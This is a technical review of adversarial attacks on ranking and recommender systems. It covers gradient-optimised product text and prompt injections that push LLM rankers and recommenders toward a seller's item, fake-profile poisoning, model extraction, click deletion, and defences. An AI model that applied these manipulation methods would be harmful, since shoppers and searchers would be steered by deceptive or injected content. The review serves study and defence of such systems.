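A seller with one page can do much less damage to the list as a whole. Suppose the first ten results are all equally relevant and an injection puts one irrelevant page in first place. The others move down and the tenth drops out, so nDCG@10 falls from 1 to 0.78. The attack has succeeded completely, but nDCG changes only moderately because it measures harm to the searcher, not the seller's gain.

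### Text optimised against a product list

Instructions to the model are easy to recognise because an ordinary product description wouldn't contain them. The RAF attack in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* instead adds at most 30 tokens (words or word fragments) that are meant to read like part of the description. The target model receives a shopper's request and a list of products with brands, prices and descriptions, and returns the products in ranked order.

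RAF writes the text one token at a time, using the model's gradients. Let $y_1,\dots,y_m$ be the tokens of the target product's name, and let $c(x)$ be the ranker's input with candidate token $x$ added to the description. The ranking loss is

$$L_{\text{rank}}(x)=-\frac1m\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log P\big(y_t\mid c(x),\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}\big)$$

The loss is low when the model is likely to start its answer with the product's name. Although the model ranks a whole list, the loss depends only on which product comes first, not on which comes second or how the competitors are ordered.

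A second loss, $L_{\text{read}}$, is low when the token is a likely continuation of the text so far. RAF uses the gradient to shortlist 512 tokens and then computes both losses exactly for each of them. It combines them as

$$L=40\,L_{\text{rank}}+w\,L_{\text{read}},\qquad w=2\cdot\frac{H_{\max}-H}{H_{\max}}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token, a measure of how uncertain the model is. When the next word is almost certain, $w$ is close to 2 and an odd choice costs the most. When many words would fit, $w$ falls towards 0 and RAF can choose the token mainly for its effect on rank.

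The researchers compared RAF with two older methods, StealthRank and Strategic Text Sequence. They shuffled the products before each run because earlier tests had always put the target product last in the prompt. The table shows the target product's average rank over four open models, where 1 is best. The paper takes 5.5 as the expected rank without an attack, which is the average position for ten products in random order.

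| Products | RAF | StealthRank | Strategic Text Sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 4.5 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Cameras | 3.4 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| Coffee machines | 3.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |

RAF moves a product up by one to two and a half places on average, which is useful to a seller but far from a reliable first place. With Strategic Text Sequence, the average rank is worse than 5.5 on every model and product type, so its text doesn't seem to help once the order is random. However, the 5.5 baseline is assumed rather than measured, and one product in the appendix has rank 11, which shouldn't be possible with ten products.

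Adding natural text without optimising for rank gave an average rank of 5.81 on Llama-3.1-8B, so a longer description isn't enough. Optimising only for rank gave 5.01, and using both losses gave 3.69. Surprisingly, restricting the wording improved the ranking. The researchers think that without this restriction, the shortlist changes too much from step to step for the search to settle.

Text written for Llama-3.1-8B transferred well to other small open models. With this text, cameras had an average rank of 3.37 on Llama, 3.49 on Mistral-7B, 3.92 on DeepSeek-7B and 3.32 on Vicuna-7B. The Vicuna result is better than the 4.03 that RAF achieved with text optimised for Vicuna itself, so differences of half a place may not mean much.

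On GPT-5.1, the average was 5.76. The researchers call this partially effective because StealthRank did slightly worse, at 5.95, but neither attack had any visible benefit over their own baseline of 5.5.

Natural wording may help the text transfer between small models, as the researchers argue, but some of the text also makes false claims that might influence any ranker. In one example, RAF's text falsely says that a novel won the Pulitzer Prize. RAF also sometimes uses the same stock phrases for different products, such as a mention of a stainless steel body, and a shop could notice the repetition.

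### Getting into the list at all

RAF and the injections start with the attacked document already in the language model's input. This assumption favors the attacker, as it did for PRADA and PAT, which lost many of their documents when the first-stage search was run again. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven attacks on Amazon product data without this assumption. The same group also reproduced the two injections.

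In their system, a first-stage search finds ten products, Qwen3-8B reranks them as a list, and the same model reads the top five and recommends three. They attacked the product that the reranker normally puts tenth. In the "fixed list" version, the attacked product is always among the ten that the reranker reads, but it reaches the recommendation step only if the reranker puts it in the top five. In the full version, the first-stage search also has to find it. The table shows averages over two search methods.

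| Attack | Found by the search | Recommended, fixed list | Recommended, full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed injection that redefines relevance | 59.3% | 43.5% | 14.8% |
| CORE, added reasons | 94.8% | 49.5% | 53.5% |
| CORE, added reviews | 92.3% | 55.0% | 46.8% |
| Tree of attacks | 88.3% | 56.8% | 40.3% |
| RAF | 76.8% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| StealthRank | 76.8% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| Strategic Text Sequence | 71.3% | 1.3% | 0.8% |

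The fixed injection's success rate falls by two thirds. Its text is unrelated to the shopper's query, so it makes the product look less relevant to the search. That can explain only part of the drop. If the search removed 41% of the attacked products and nothing else changed, the success rate would still be about 26%. The products that remain also do worse in the reranking than they did with the fixed list.

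CORE and the tree of attacks use a language model to rewrite the injected text in response to the system's answers. The version of CORE that adds reasons does slightly better in the full system than with the fixed list because its text repeats the query. This repetition is close to keyword stuffing and helps the search find the product.

Yin and colleagues conclude that attacks like RAF fail before they reach the recommending model. RAF succeeded in under 2% of cases even with the fixed list, where the reranker put the product in its top five only 5% of the time, so the search isn't the main obstacle. Poor transfer between models isn't the reason either, because RAF used Qwen3-8B's own gradients, though its text was optimised for the recommendation step and not for the reranking. Starting from tenth place is also harder than starting from a random position, and gaining two places would not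 put the product in the top five. The average ranks in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* and the success rates here may therefore be compatible.

The reranker and the recommending model were also most vulnerable at different positions in the prompt. Moving the attacked product from sixth to tenth place helped it in the reranking but hurt it in the final recommendation. Both steps used Qwen3-8B, so the difference must come from the task or the prompt.

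Bigdeli and colleagues found that CRAFT's promotional sentences, which contain no instructions, were also less effective when transferred to a listwise reranker. Each of the two tests used only one listwise model, so they don't show that listwise ranking weakens attacks in general.

### Newer models

In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as recommenders that read web pages and rank options such as hotels or restaurants. They saved the pages each model found for a query. An attacking model then edited one business's page, the recommender answered again from the same set of pages, and a third model reported the business's new rank. The attacking model had up to 20 attempts, each using one of 23 editing techniques.

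The attack reached first place in 62 of 124 trials. The successful edits worked 80.5% of the time on average when the researchers ran them again in new sessions. Plain claims that a business ranks first, and ready-made lists with it at the top, generally worked better than direct commands to the model, though the size of the difference depended on the model.

This is a change from the 2025 results, in which direct instructions succeeded almost every time. The low figure for GPT-5.4 in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* fits the trend, and so does GPT-5.1's lack of response to RAF, although RAF contains no commands. More capable models evidently aren't always more likely to follow hidden instructions, and some newer models may have learned to discount instructions in documents. A false statement about a hotel is harder to discount, because the model has to rely on what the pages say about hotels to recommend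 one.

Caville and colleagues kept the set of pages fixed, so they did not test whether a new search would still return the edited pages. But an edited page that praises a hotel is still about the hotel, unlike the injection that failed on Amazon products, so a search engine would be less likely to drop it.

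## Fake profiles and false clicks in systems that learn from users

The attacks described so far change a trained model's input, such as a photograph or a web page. Attackers can also target recommenders through their training data, because recommenders learn from what users do and anyone can become a user. A seller can register fake accounts, give them histories that include the seller's product, and wait for the recommender to train on them. Recommender researchers call this kind of poisoning profile injection or shilling.

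### What a recommender learns from a click

Most recommenders learn from records of what people bought, watched or visited. The entry $x_{ui}$ is 1 if user $u$ consumed item $i$ and 0 if there is no record, so a 0 is only weak evidence of dislike. Matrix factorisation, a standard design, gives each user a vector $p_u$ and each item a vector $q_i$, and scores item $i$ for user $u$ as $r_{ui}=p_u\cdot q_i$.

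Pointwise training fits each score to its own record, usually with a larger weight $w_{ui}$ on the 1s:

$$L_{\text{point}}=\sum_{u,i}w_{ui}\,(x_{ui}-r_{ui})^2$$

Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, objected that the usual methods did not optimise the ranking directly. Their loss, Bayesian personalised ranking, compares an item $i$ that the user consumed with an item $j$ that the user did not:

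$$L_{\text{BPR}}=\sum_{u,i,j}\log\left(1+e^{-(r_{ui}-r_{uj})}\right)$$

This is RankNet's loss with consumption in place of a rater's preference. A listwise recommender uses a softmax loss, which resembles ListNet's but covers the whole catalogue:

$$L_{\text{list}}=-\sum_{u,i}x_{ui}\log\frac{e^{r_{ui}}}{\sum_j e^{r_{uj}}}$$

Suppose a fake user $v$ clicks the item $t$ that the attacker wants to promote. With squared error and learning rate $\alpha$, one training step on that click adds $2\alpha w(1-r_{vt})\,p_v$ to the item's vector. If the user vectors stay fixed, a real user's score for the item changes by

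$$\Delta r_{ut}=2\alpha w\,(1-r_{vt})\,(p_u\cdot p_v)$$

With $\alpha=0.01$, $w=20$ and $r_{vt}=0$, the score rises by 0.32 for a real user with $p_u\cdot p_v=0.8$ and falls by 0.08 for one with $p_u\cdot p_v=-0.2$. A fake user therefore promotes the item to people with similar tastes and can demote it for people with opposite tastes. The fake user's other clicks determine $p_v$, so the attacker spends most of the effort choosing those clicks.

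BPR and the softmax loss also move the item's vector towards $p_v$, but by a different amount. They differ in which other items they push away. We would therefore not expect switching between these losses to give much protection. *Preventing the Popular Item Embedding Based Attack in Federated Recommendations* (2025) reports one test consistent with this. Its poisoning attack on recommenders that train jointly on users' devices remained effective on a small film dataset when the devices trained with BPR.

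### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Early attackers chose the other clicks by rules of thumb, such as random items or popular ones. Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, treat the choice as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_{\hat X}\;L_{\text{adv}}(R_{\theta^*})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\Big[L_{\text{train}}(X,R_\theta)+L_{\text{train}}(\hat X,\hat R_\theta)\Big]$$

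Here $X$ holds the real records, $\hat X$ the fake ones, and $R_\theta$ and $\hat R_\theta$ the scores that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives real and fake users. The inner problem is ordinary training on the mixture. The outer problem is to choose fake records so that the resulting model promotes the item to real users:

$$L_{\text{adv}}=-\sum_{u}\log\frac{e^{r_{ut}}}{\sum_i e^{r_{ui}}}$$

The main surrogate learns by weighted squared error, so this attack combines pointwise training with a listwise attack loss.

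The attacker can't try every combination. With 131 fake users and about 14,000 items, there are more than 1.8 million yes-or-no choices. Tang and colleagues therefore use gradients and round the results to 0 or 1. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_{\hat X}L_{\text{adv}}=\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial\hat X}+\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial\theta^*}\cdot\frac{\partial\theta^*}{\partial\hat X}$$

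The second term measures how the fake records change the trained model. In matrix factorisation trained by gradient descent, this term is the whole gradient, because a fake click doesn't enter a real user's score directly. According to Tang and colleagues, all earlier gradient-based attacks ignored the second term. Those attacks could ignore it only by using surrogate models in which the first term isn't zero.

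Computing the second term exactly requires storing the model after every training step and working backwards through all the steps. An approximation that works back through only the last few steps uses less memory and computation. On a synthetic dataset with 900 real users, 100 fake users and 300 items, working back through all 100 steps put the promoted item in the top ten for 56.8% of real users, compared with 36.8% when working back through only five.

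### One set of fake users against six recommenders

The transfer tests use Gowalla, a dataset of 13,100 people's check-ins at 14,000 venues. The attacker sees the data but not the target model, and adds 131 fake users, 1% of the real number. The researchers then train each target model from scratch on the combined data. Each attack promotes five venues together and scores a hit for each real user whose top 50 includes at least one of them.

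The table shows the hit rate before and after the attack, with fake users computed on matrix factorisation.

| Recommender under attack | Most popular 5% of venues | Least popular half |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 10.14% → 14.05% | 0.05% → 1.83% |
| Item-based autoencoder | 10.43% → 12.68% | 0.05% → 1.39% |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 11.77% → 12.54% | 0.18% → 1.75% |
| Mult-VAE | 9.57% → 16.82% | 0.25% → 1.14% |
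| Collaborative metric learning | 11.59% → 15.95% | 0.19% → 1.74% |
| Item-based nearest neighbours | 14.98% → 25.54% | 0.69% → 1.94% |

The attack transfers to every recommender, and for popular venues it produces larger gains on three of the others than on matrix factorisation itself. Unpopular venues gain fewer percentage points in hit rate than popular ones, which supports Tang and colleagues' conclusion that unpopular items are harder to promote. However, their relative gains are far larger because their hit rate starts near zero.

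Three of these targets learn from different signals. Matrix factorisation fits labels, collaborative metric learning uses a hinge loss on pairs, and Mult-VAE fits a probability distribution over the catalogue. For popular venues, the attack adds 7.3 points to Mult-VAE, 4.4 to metric learning and 3.9 to matrix factorisation. For unpopular venues, the order reverses, with gains of 0.9, 1.6 and 1.8 points respectively. These results don't suggest that one kind of training signal makes a recommender generally easier to poison, though the three models differ in much more than their losses.

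How well the attacker solves the optimisation problem seems to matter more. Another version of the attack used matrix factorisation with the same attack loss, but trained the surrogate by a different method and kept only the first term of the gradient. It transferred much worse in most cases.

### Pairs or the whole catalogue in the attack loss

Attackers can also write the outer loss with pairs. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation*, set the two common choices side by side. One is the softmax loss above. The other compares the promoted item with each item in the user's current top list $\Gamma_u$:

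$$L_{\text{pair}}=\sum_u\sum_{i\in\Gamma_u}g(r_{ui}-r_{ut}),\qquad g(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z/b}}$$

Both losses fall as $r_{ut}$ rises, but they can give more weight to different users. The attacker must use one set of fake profiles for all users, so this weighting affects which profiles it chooses. With $b=1$, the pairwise loss pushes the item's score up about 80 times as hard when the item trails another by 1 point as when it trails by 6. The pairwise attacker therefore concentrates on users for whom the item is close to the top list. The softmax loss pushes with strength $1-P_u(t)$, where $P_u(t)$ is the item's current probability. In a large catalogue, this strength is close to 1 for nearly every user, including those who will never see the item.

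This difference comes from the S-shape of $g$, not from the use of pairs. A RankNet loss on the same pairs would push the item hardest where it trails most. A study that simply compared "the pairwise loss" with "the listwise loss" could easily attribute the effect of the S-shape to the use of pairs.

No study seems to vary the attack loss across labels, pairs and lists on one recommender while keeping everything else fixed. Zhao and colleagues point out that both losses tend to push out items the user wants, and that the resulting drop in accuracy can reveal the attack. Their objective promotes the chosen item and the user's preferred item together, much as the image attacks penalised changes to the other search results. They also limit how often the fake histories repeat the promoted item. They report stronger promotion than earlier attacks and the smallest loss of accuracy on two recommenders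 and three datasets.

### Copying a recommender without its data

*Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* (Yue, He and colleagues, 2021) drops Tang's assumption that the attacker can see the users' records. It targets sequential recommenders, which predict the next item from the order of a user's past items. The attacker knows the type of model but sees only its top 100 recommendations for any history they submit.

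To build a history for a query, the attacker starts with one random item, gets the target model's recommendations, picks one of them as the next item, and repeats until the history is long enough. The resulting sequences resemble real behaviour because the model learned from real behaviour. Fully random histories would make poor queries because real people don't choose items at random.

As with the copied text rankers, the ranked lists become pairs for training. If $s_1,\dots,s_{100}$ are the copy's scores for the returned items in order, and $n_1,\dots,n_{100}$ its scores for random other items, the loss is

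$$L_{\text{copy}}=\frac{1}{99}\sum_{i=1}^{99}\max(0,\,s_{i+1}-s_i+\lambda_1)+\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\max(0,\,n_i-s_i+\lambda_2)$$

The first part of the loss compares neighbouring items in the list, and the second keeps other items below the list. This loss preserves the whole order, unlike PRADA's, which also uses 99 pairs per list. But it gives a swap of places 1 and 2 the same weight as a swap of places 99 and 100.

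Yue and colleagues tested three recommenders (NARM, SASRec and BERT4Rec) on films, video games and beauty products. On average, copies trained on the generated histories shared 57.4% of their top ten with the target, compared with 45.2% for copies trained on random histories. Both were trained with the same loss, so the 12-point gain came from better queries alone. A more accurate copy did not always match the target more closely. For NARM on video games, the copy trained on random histories found the user's next item more often than the copy trained on generated histories (84.9% compared with 80.6%) but agreed less with the target (64.2% compared with 72.2%).

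The paper limits the attacker to 5,000 queries but counts a whole history as one query. The film histories have 200 items and the attacker collects a list at each step, so the attacker collects about a million lists in total. On a website that limits requests, that would be much harder than making 5,000 requests.

The attacker can use the copy in two ways. Profile pollution adds items to a real user's history, for instance through malware, and needs no retraining. Poisoning adds fake users, again equal to 1% of the number of real users. Both attacks use gradients of a softmax loss on the copy, so the signal within one attack changes from lists to pairs to a list loss.

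The next table shows nDCG@10 for items of medium popularity, averaged across the three recommenders. The promoted item is treated as the only relevant one, so the score is 1 if it ranks first and 0.29 if it ranks tenth. The researchers ranked it against 100 random items, which is an easier test than ranking it against the full catalogue.

| Dataset | Before | Items added to real histories | Fake users added |
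|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.036 | 0.893 | 0.056 |
| Video games | 0.011 | 0.359 | 0.020 |
| Beauty products | 0.027 | 0.256 | 0.220 |

Pollution is far stronger than poisoning on films and games, which makes sense because the attacker edits the history that the model reads. It also depends more on the quality of the copy. For NARM, items chosen with the copy achieved 94.8% of the effect of items chosen with the target itself on films, but only 55.6% on beauty products, where the copy was worse. Poisoning gave comparable results with the copy and the target. Yue and colleagues suggest that the method for generating fake users is the bottleneck, in which case a more faithful copy would not help much.

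### Adding a list loss to the copy

A newer attack tests whether the copy improves when training also uses a listwise loss. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems*, keep Yue's pairwise loss and add a second term. It gives the item at position $j$ of the returned list the target probability

$$P(j)=\frac{\exp(a^{\,j-1}/\tau)}{\sum_m\exp(a^{\,m-1}/\tau)}$$

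and penalises the copy when its own probabilities differ. The idea is that users pay most attention to the top of a list, so the copy should too.

Across the same three recommenders and datasets, average top-ten agreement is 57.4% with the pairwise loss and 62.7% with the combined loss. Agreement on the first item rises from 50.6% to 55.3%. The combined loss does better in all nine cases, which may be some of the best evidence that a list contains useful information that a pairwise loss misses.

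But the comparison may not be fair. In four of the nine cases, every figure for the pairwise copy is identical to the one Yue and colleagues published in 2021, although the target models' own accuracy is different. In a fifth case, only the top-ten agreement differs, at 60.7% here and 66.7% in the 2021 paper. Some baselines may therefore come from the 2021 paper and not from copies of the new targets. The comparison also lacks a version with only the list loss.

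The explanation about attention is doubtful too. To illustrate the method, Zhang and colleagues give three items weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With the settings they report ($a=0.97$ and a temperature of 0.5), the formula gives 0.35, 0.33 and 0.31. Agreement improved as $a$ rose from 0.7 to 0.97, and a higher $a$ makes the weights fall more slowly down the list. The gain, if it's real, probably comes from using the order of the whole list rather than from concentrating on the top.

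The better copy helped the attack only slightly. For BERT4Rec on films, the reported success of profile pollution rose from 0.817 to 0.837.

### Language models as recommenders

Attackers can also use fake profiles when the recommender is a language model. The attacker in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) sees only part of the users' data and can open a few fake accounts, much like the attackers above. But this attacker also can't see the platform's prompt, and must build any surrogate model without it.

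Language models can also write part of the fake profile. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses them to add reviews to the fake ratings, because earlier fake reviews were so poor that they made attacks weaker and easier to notice. *LLM4MEA* (Zhao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to copy sequential recommenders without the training data, a task Yue and colleagues also tackled.

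In *The Like Trap* (2026), the user is an AI agent, and the recommender chooses posts by similarity and likes. Earlier research on harmful posts assumed that the agent had already seen them, but here the attacker first has to get the post recommended.

Other recent attacks try to make fake profiles more effective. *IndirectAD* (2025) links the promoted item to users through a "trigger" item and needs fewer fake profiles than direct promotion. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) aims to make profiles computed on a surrogate model transfer better to the target system.

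### Deleting clicks to control a list

In online learning to rank, the system shows a list, observes the clicks, and updates its estimates before showing the next list, without waiting for retraining. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who can change clicks before the ranker receives them. Each click labels one item, but the attacker uses these labels to control what appears in a list.

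The targets are upper confidence bound (UCB) rankers. A UCB ranker scores each item by its observed click rate plus a bonus that shrinks as the ranker collects more data on the item. It then shows the $K$ items with the highest scores. The bonus ensures that the ranker occasionally shows items it has little data on.

To promote one item in such a system, the attacker makes the others look worse. Suppose first that the ranker shows only one item at a time. The attacker deletes clicks on every other item $a$ so that its recorded click rate satisfies

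$$\hat\mu_a\le\hat\mu_t-2\beta(N_t)-\Delta_0,\qquad\beta(N)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{\pi^2nN^2}{3\delta}}$$

where $\hat\mu_t$ is the promoted item's click rate, $N_t$ the number of times the ranker has shown it, $n$ the number of items, $\delta$ the permitted chance of failure, and $\Delta_0$ a safety margin. The term $2\beta$ allows for uncertainty about the promoted item.

Earlier attacks of this kind could subtract any amount from a reward, but a click can only be kept or deleted, so the rule can become impossible to satisfy. Suppose the rule limits a competitor to an average of 0.3 clicks per showing, and the ranker has shown it ten times, with three clicks left after deletions. The promoted item then gets few clicks by chance, and the limit drops to 0.1. At the eleventh showing the competitor may have only 1.1 clicks in total, but the ranker has already recorded three, which the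 attacker can't remove. Zuo and colleagues therefore keep using the old limit of 0.3 until the new one becomes achievable. The old limit allows 3.3 clicks, so the attacker can meet it by deleting the new click if there is one. They prove that this is always possible.

When the ranker shows a list, the attacker also has to decide what fills the other places. The attacker picks $K-1$ random companions for the promoted item, leaves the clicks on these $K$ items alone, and keeps every other item below all of them. Without companions, the attacker would have to keep deleting clicks on whatever filled the remaining places. Under this attack, the ranker nearly always shows the promoted item with the same $K-1$ random items, which users and anyone monitoring the ranking's quality would probably notice.

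The details of the attack depend on how users click. In the position-based model, a user looks at position $k$ with probability $\kappa_k$ and may click several items. In the cascade model, the user reads from the top and stops at the first click, so there is at most one click. When the attacker deletes a click in the cascade model and one of the $K$ protected items is further down the list, the attacker moves the click to that item, so the record looks like that of a user who kept reading.

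### What the guarantee promises

An attack succeeds, by Zuo and colleagues' definition, if the promoted item is in the list for all but a vanishing share of the $T$ rounds, while the number of changed clicks is also a vanishing share of $T$. The item doesn't have to come first. For the position-based model they prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of rounds with the item in the list is at least

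$$T-(n-K)\,\frac{1+\epsilon}{2\kappa_K^2\Delta_0^2}\,\log T$$

where $\epsilon$ is a setting of the ranker. The cost also grows only with $\log T$.

At realistic lengths the bound can be very weak. With 16 items, 8 places, $\epsilon=0.1$, $\Delta_0=0.1$ and 100,000 rounds, the theorem guarantees about 79,700 rounds if users look at the last place half of the time. If they look at it one time in ten, the subtracted term is about 507,000, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With 100 items and 10 places, it guarantees nothing even when users look at the last place half of the time. The cascade bound has a similar problem because it divides by the product of the click probabilities of the $K-1$ most attractive items.

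The theorems also assume that the attacker sees every list and can change every click, and that each item has a fixed click probability. A click farm is weaker than this attacker because it can add clicks but can't delete those of real users.

When the ranker's algorithm is unknown, Zuo and colleagues delete clicks at random. If an outside item has a click rate of 0.8 and the weakest protected item has 0.2, deleting three quarters of the outside item's clicks lowers its rate to 0.2, and the attack deletes slightly more to allow for uncertainty. This works on any ranker that shows inferior items in only about $\log T$ rounds, but the bound on the number of clicks deleted is higher.

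### Simulated clicks

The experiments ran for 100,000 rounds, with 16 items and 8 places on synthetic data, and 100 items and 10 places on data from MovieLens, a film-rating site. The MovieLens click probabilities come from real ratings, but the clicks are simulated. The experiments compare the attack with a crude one that also picks random companions but deletes every click on outside items.

Both attacks put the promoted item in the list about equally often. In the position-based model, Zuo and colleagues' attack changed 50% fewer clicks than the other attack on the synthetic data and 40% fewer on MovieLens. In the cascade model, it changed about 30% fewer on the synthetic data and more than 50% fewer on MovieLens. Deleting clicks on everything except the promoted item, without using companions, failed in both models despite changing a very large number of clicks.

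So the careful calculation reduces the number of clicks the attacker has to manipulate but doesn't make the attack more successful. The reduction is limited partly because the attacker has to be cautious early on. With 16 items and $\delta=0.1$, $2\beta$ is still 0.20 after the ranker has shown the promoted item 1,000 times. If $\Delta_0$ is 0.1 and the promoted item's click rate is below 0.3, the careful attack is still deleting every outside click then.

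### Changing the list, or attacking and leaving

In *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models*, Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2023) give the attacker the harder goal of getting the promoted item ranked first in nearly every round. One of their two attacks changes the list that users see without altering their clicks. The attacker adds unattractive items to the catalogue. Whenever the ranker chooses a real competitor, the attacker shows users an even less attractive item in its place, and the ranker attributes the lack of clicks to the competitor. The ranker eventually learns to put the promoted item first and the unattractive items below it.

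The advantage is that the clicks are genuine, so they fit whatever click model the users follow. The attack works on any ranker that learns to show the single best list in nearly all rounds. But the attacker has to change the page on users' computers, for example with a malicious browser extension.

The other attack, called attack-then-quit, exploits rankers that make permanent decisions. BatchRank and TopRank compare items until they have enough evidence to place one above another, and then stop testing that choice. For a short period, the attacker reports a click on the promoted item every time it appears and no clicks on anything else, and then leaves. Against BatchRank this period lasts $16\,n\log T$ rounds, which is about 9,200 for a catalogue of $n = 50$ items and $T = 100{,}000$ total rounds. A list in which everyone clicks one item and nobody clicks any other would be easy to spot,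 though Wang and colleagues call the attack stealthy because it never reports more clicks than the click model allows.

TopRank is a pairwise learner, since it records that one item beats another once the difference in their clicks is large enough. Each false report therefore counts as a win for the promoted item over every item it is compared with. The same attack works on BatchRank, which estimates how attractive each item is and then splits the items into groups. Both rankers are vulnerable because they never reverse a decision. In the simulations, attack-then-quit put the promoted item first in almost every round against both. Replacing items in the list took about 60,000 rounds against BatchRank in the position-based model, compared with about 500 against TopRank.

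## Defences and what they protect

Most defences are designed to make the ranker resist one attack. A search engine faces many attacks at once, so it matters whether, for example, a defence against synonym swaps also works against keyword stuffing. Some studies check this, but several test a defence only on the attack it was designed to resist.

### Training on the worst case

In adversarial training, the ranker learns from attacked examples. For each training example $x$, an inner attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ within the budget that raises the loss most. The developer then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss on the perturbed example:

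$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L(x+\delta;\theta)\Big]$$

The loss determines which perturbation counts as the worst. Suppose a ranker gives pages A, B and C scores equal to their grades, which are 2, 1 and 0. One small change to the query raises all three scores by 1 and doesn't change the order. Another raises only C's score, from 0 to 1.1, which puts C above B.

| Change | Squared error | RankNet loss | ListNet loss |
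|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| All scores rise by 1 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| C's score rises by 1.1 | 1.21 | 1.40 | 0.91 |

The inner attack finds the harmful change when the loss is RankNet or ListNet, but with squared error it finds the harmless one, so the ranker trains against a perturbation that never alters a results page.

### Limiting how far an image can move

The researchers behind *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* first tried to apply standard adversarial training to image ranking directly. The training loss diverged, possibly because the adversarial examples were too strong. They then noticed that promotion and demotion push an image's features in different directions, but both have to push them a long way. Their inner attacker therefore ignores the ranking and moves the features of an image $c$ as far as it can:

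$$\max_{\|r\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;d(c+r,\,c)$$

Training applies the usual triplet loss to perturbed versions of the query, the similar image and the dissimilar image. The attack that creates these perturbations needs only one image at a time, although the training loss is pairwise. Training includes no promotion or demotion attacks, so testing the network on them shows whether the protection extends to attacks not used in training.

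Each cell in the next table gives the result without the defence, then with it. Recall@1 is the share of ordinary queries with a correct first result. The other columns again give the chosen image's position as a percentage of the way down the list. This position starts at about 50 for promotion and near 0 for demotion.

| Dataset and budget | Recall@1, no attack | Promotion, item edited | Demotion, item edited | Promotion, query edited | Demotion, query edited |
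|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30% | 99.1 → 98.3 | 2.1 → 30.7 | 93.9 → 7.0 | 6.3 → 33.2 | 8.6 → 2.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30% | 88.8 → 79.6 | 1.3 → 32.5 | 100.0 → 11.2 | 6.3 → 39.3 | 12.6 → 3.9 |
| Online Products, 1% | 63.1 → 46.4 | 0.0 → 7.5 | 99.7 → 66.4 | 4.8 → 16.1 | 54.9 → 26.7 |
| Online Products, 6% | 63.1 → 46.4 | 0.0 → 0.1 | 100.0 → 97.3 | 1.1 → 6.9 | 73.8 → 51.4 |

The defence weakens all four attacks on every dataset, but it reduces retrieval accuracy most and protects least on the product photographs, which are closest to a real shop. Recall@1 falls by 17 points there, and an edit within the 1% budget still pushes a rival's product two thirds of the way down the list.

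The promotion figures are less bad for the defence than they look. The test set has about 60,000 product photographs, so a promoted image 7.5% of the way down the ranking is around position 4,500, where no shopper would see it. At a 6% budget, though, the promoted image reaches roughly position 60.

In the same experiments, undefended networks trained with a contrastive loss resisted the attacks better than those trained with a triplet loss. This is rare evidence of how the target's training signal affects its vulnerability. A contrastive loss pulls a query and one image together or pushes them apart depending on the label, which makes it pointwise in ranking terms, while the triplet loss is pairwise. The researchers suggest that the contrastive loss packs images of the same class more tightly, so the difference may come from the shape of the feature space rather than the number of images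 in the loss.

Zhou and colleagues later also tried a pairwise inner attack in *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking*. The attack pulls a similar and a dissimilar image towards each other, and the network learns to keep them apart.

### Protecting pairs in a recommender

He, He and colleagues (2018) brought adversarial training to recommenders in *Adversarial Personalized Ranking*. Their method, APR, keeps the pairwise BPR loss and adds a second copy of it, computed after a worst-case change $\Delta$ to the model's parameters $\Theta$:

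$$L_{\text{APR}}(\Theta)=L_{\text{BPR}}(\Theta)+\alpha\,L_{\text{BPR}}(\Theta+\Delta^*),\qquad \Delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\rho}L_{\text{BPR}}(\Theta+\Delta)$$

For one user and one pair of items, the inner problem has an exact answer if the attacker can change only the user's vector $p_u$. Item $i$ leads item $j$ by $p_u\cdot(q_i-q_j)$. The worst change of length $\rho$ points from $q_i$ towards $q_j$ and reduces the lead to

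$$p_u\cdot(q_i-q_j)-\rho\,\|q_i-q_j\|$$

For $p_u=(1,0)$ and $q_i=(0.8,0.6)$, items at $(0.6,0.6)$ and $(0.6,-0.8)$ both score 0.2 below item $i$, so plain BPR treats the two pairs identically. With $\rho=0.2$, the attack cuts item $i$'s lead over the first item to 0.16 but leaves it 0.08 behind the second, which is farther from $q_i$. APR therefore gives more weight to the second pair.

APR is unusual among defences because it also made recommendations more accurate. He et al. report an average relative improvement of 11.2% over BPR. However, *Understanding the Effects of Adversarial Personalized Ranking Optimization Method on Recommendation Quality* (2021) finds that APR amplifies the bias towards popular items more than BPR does.

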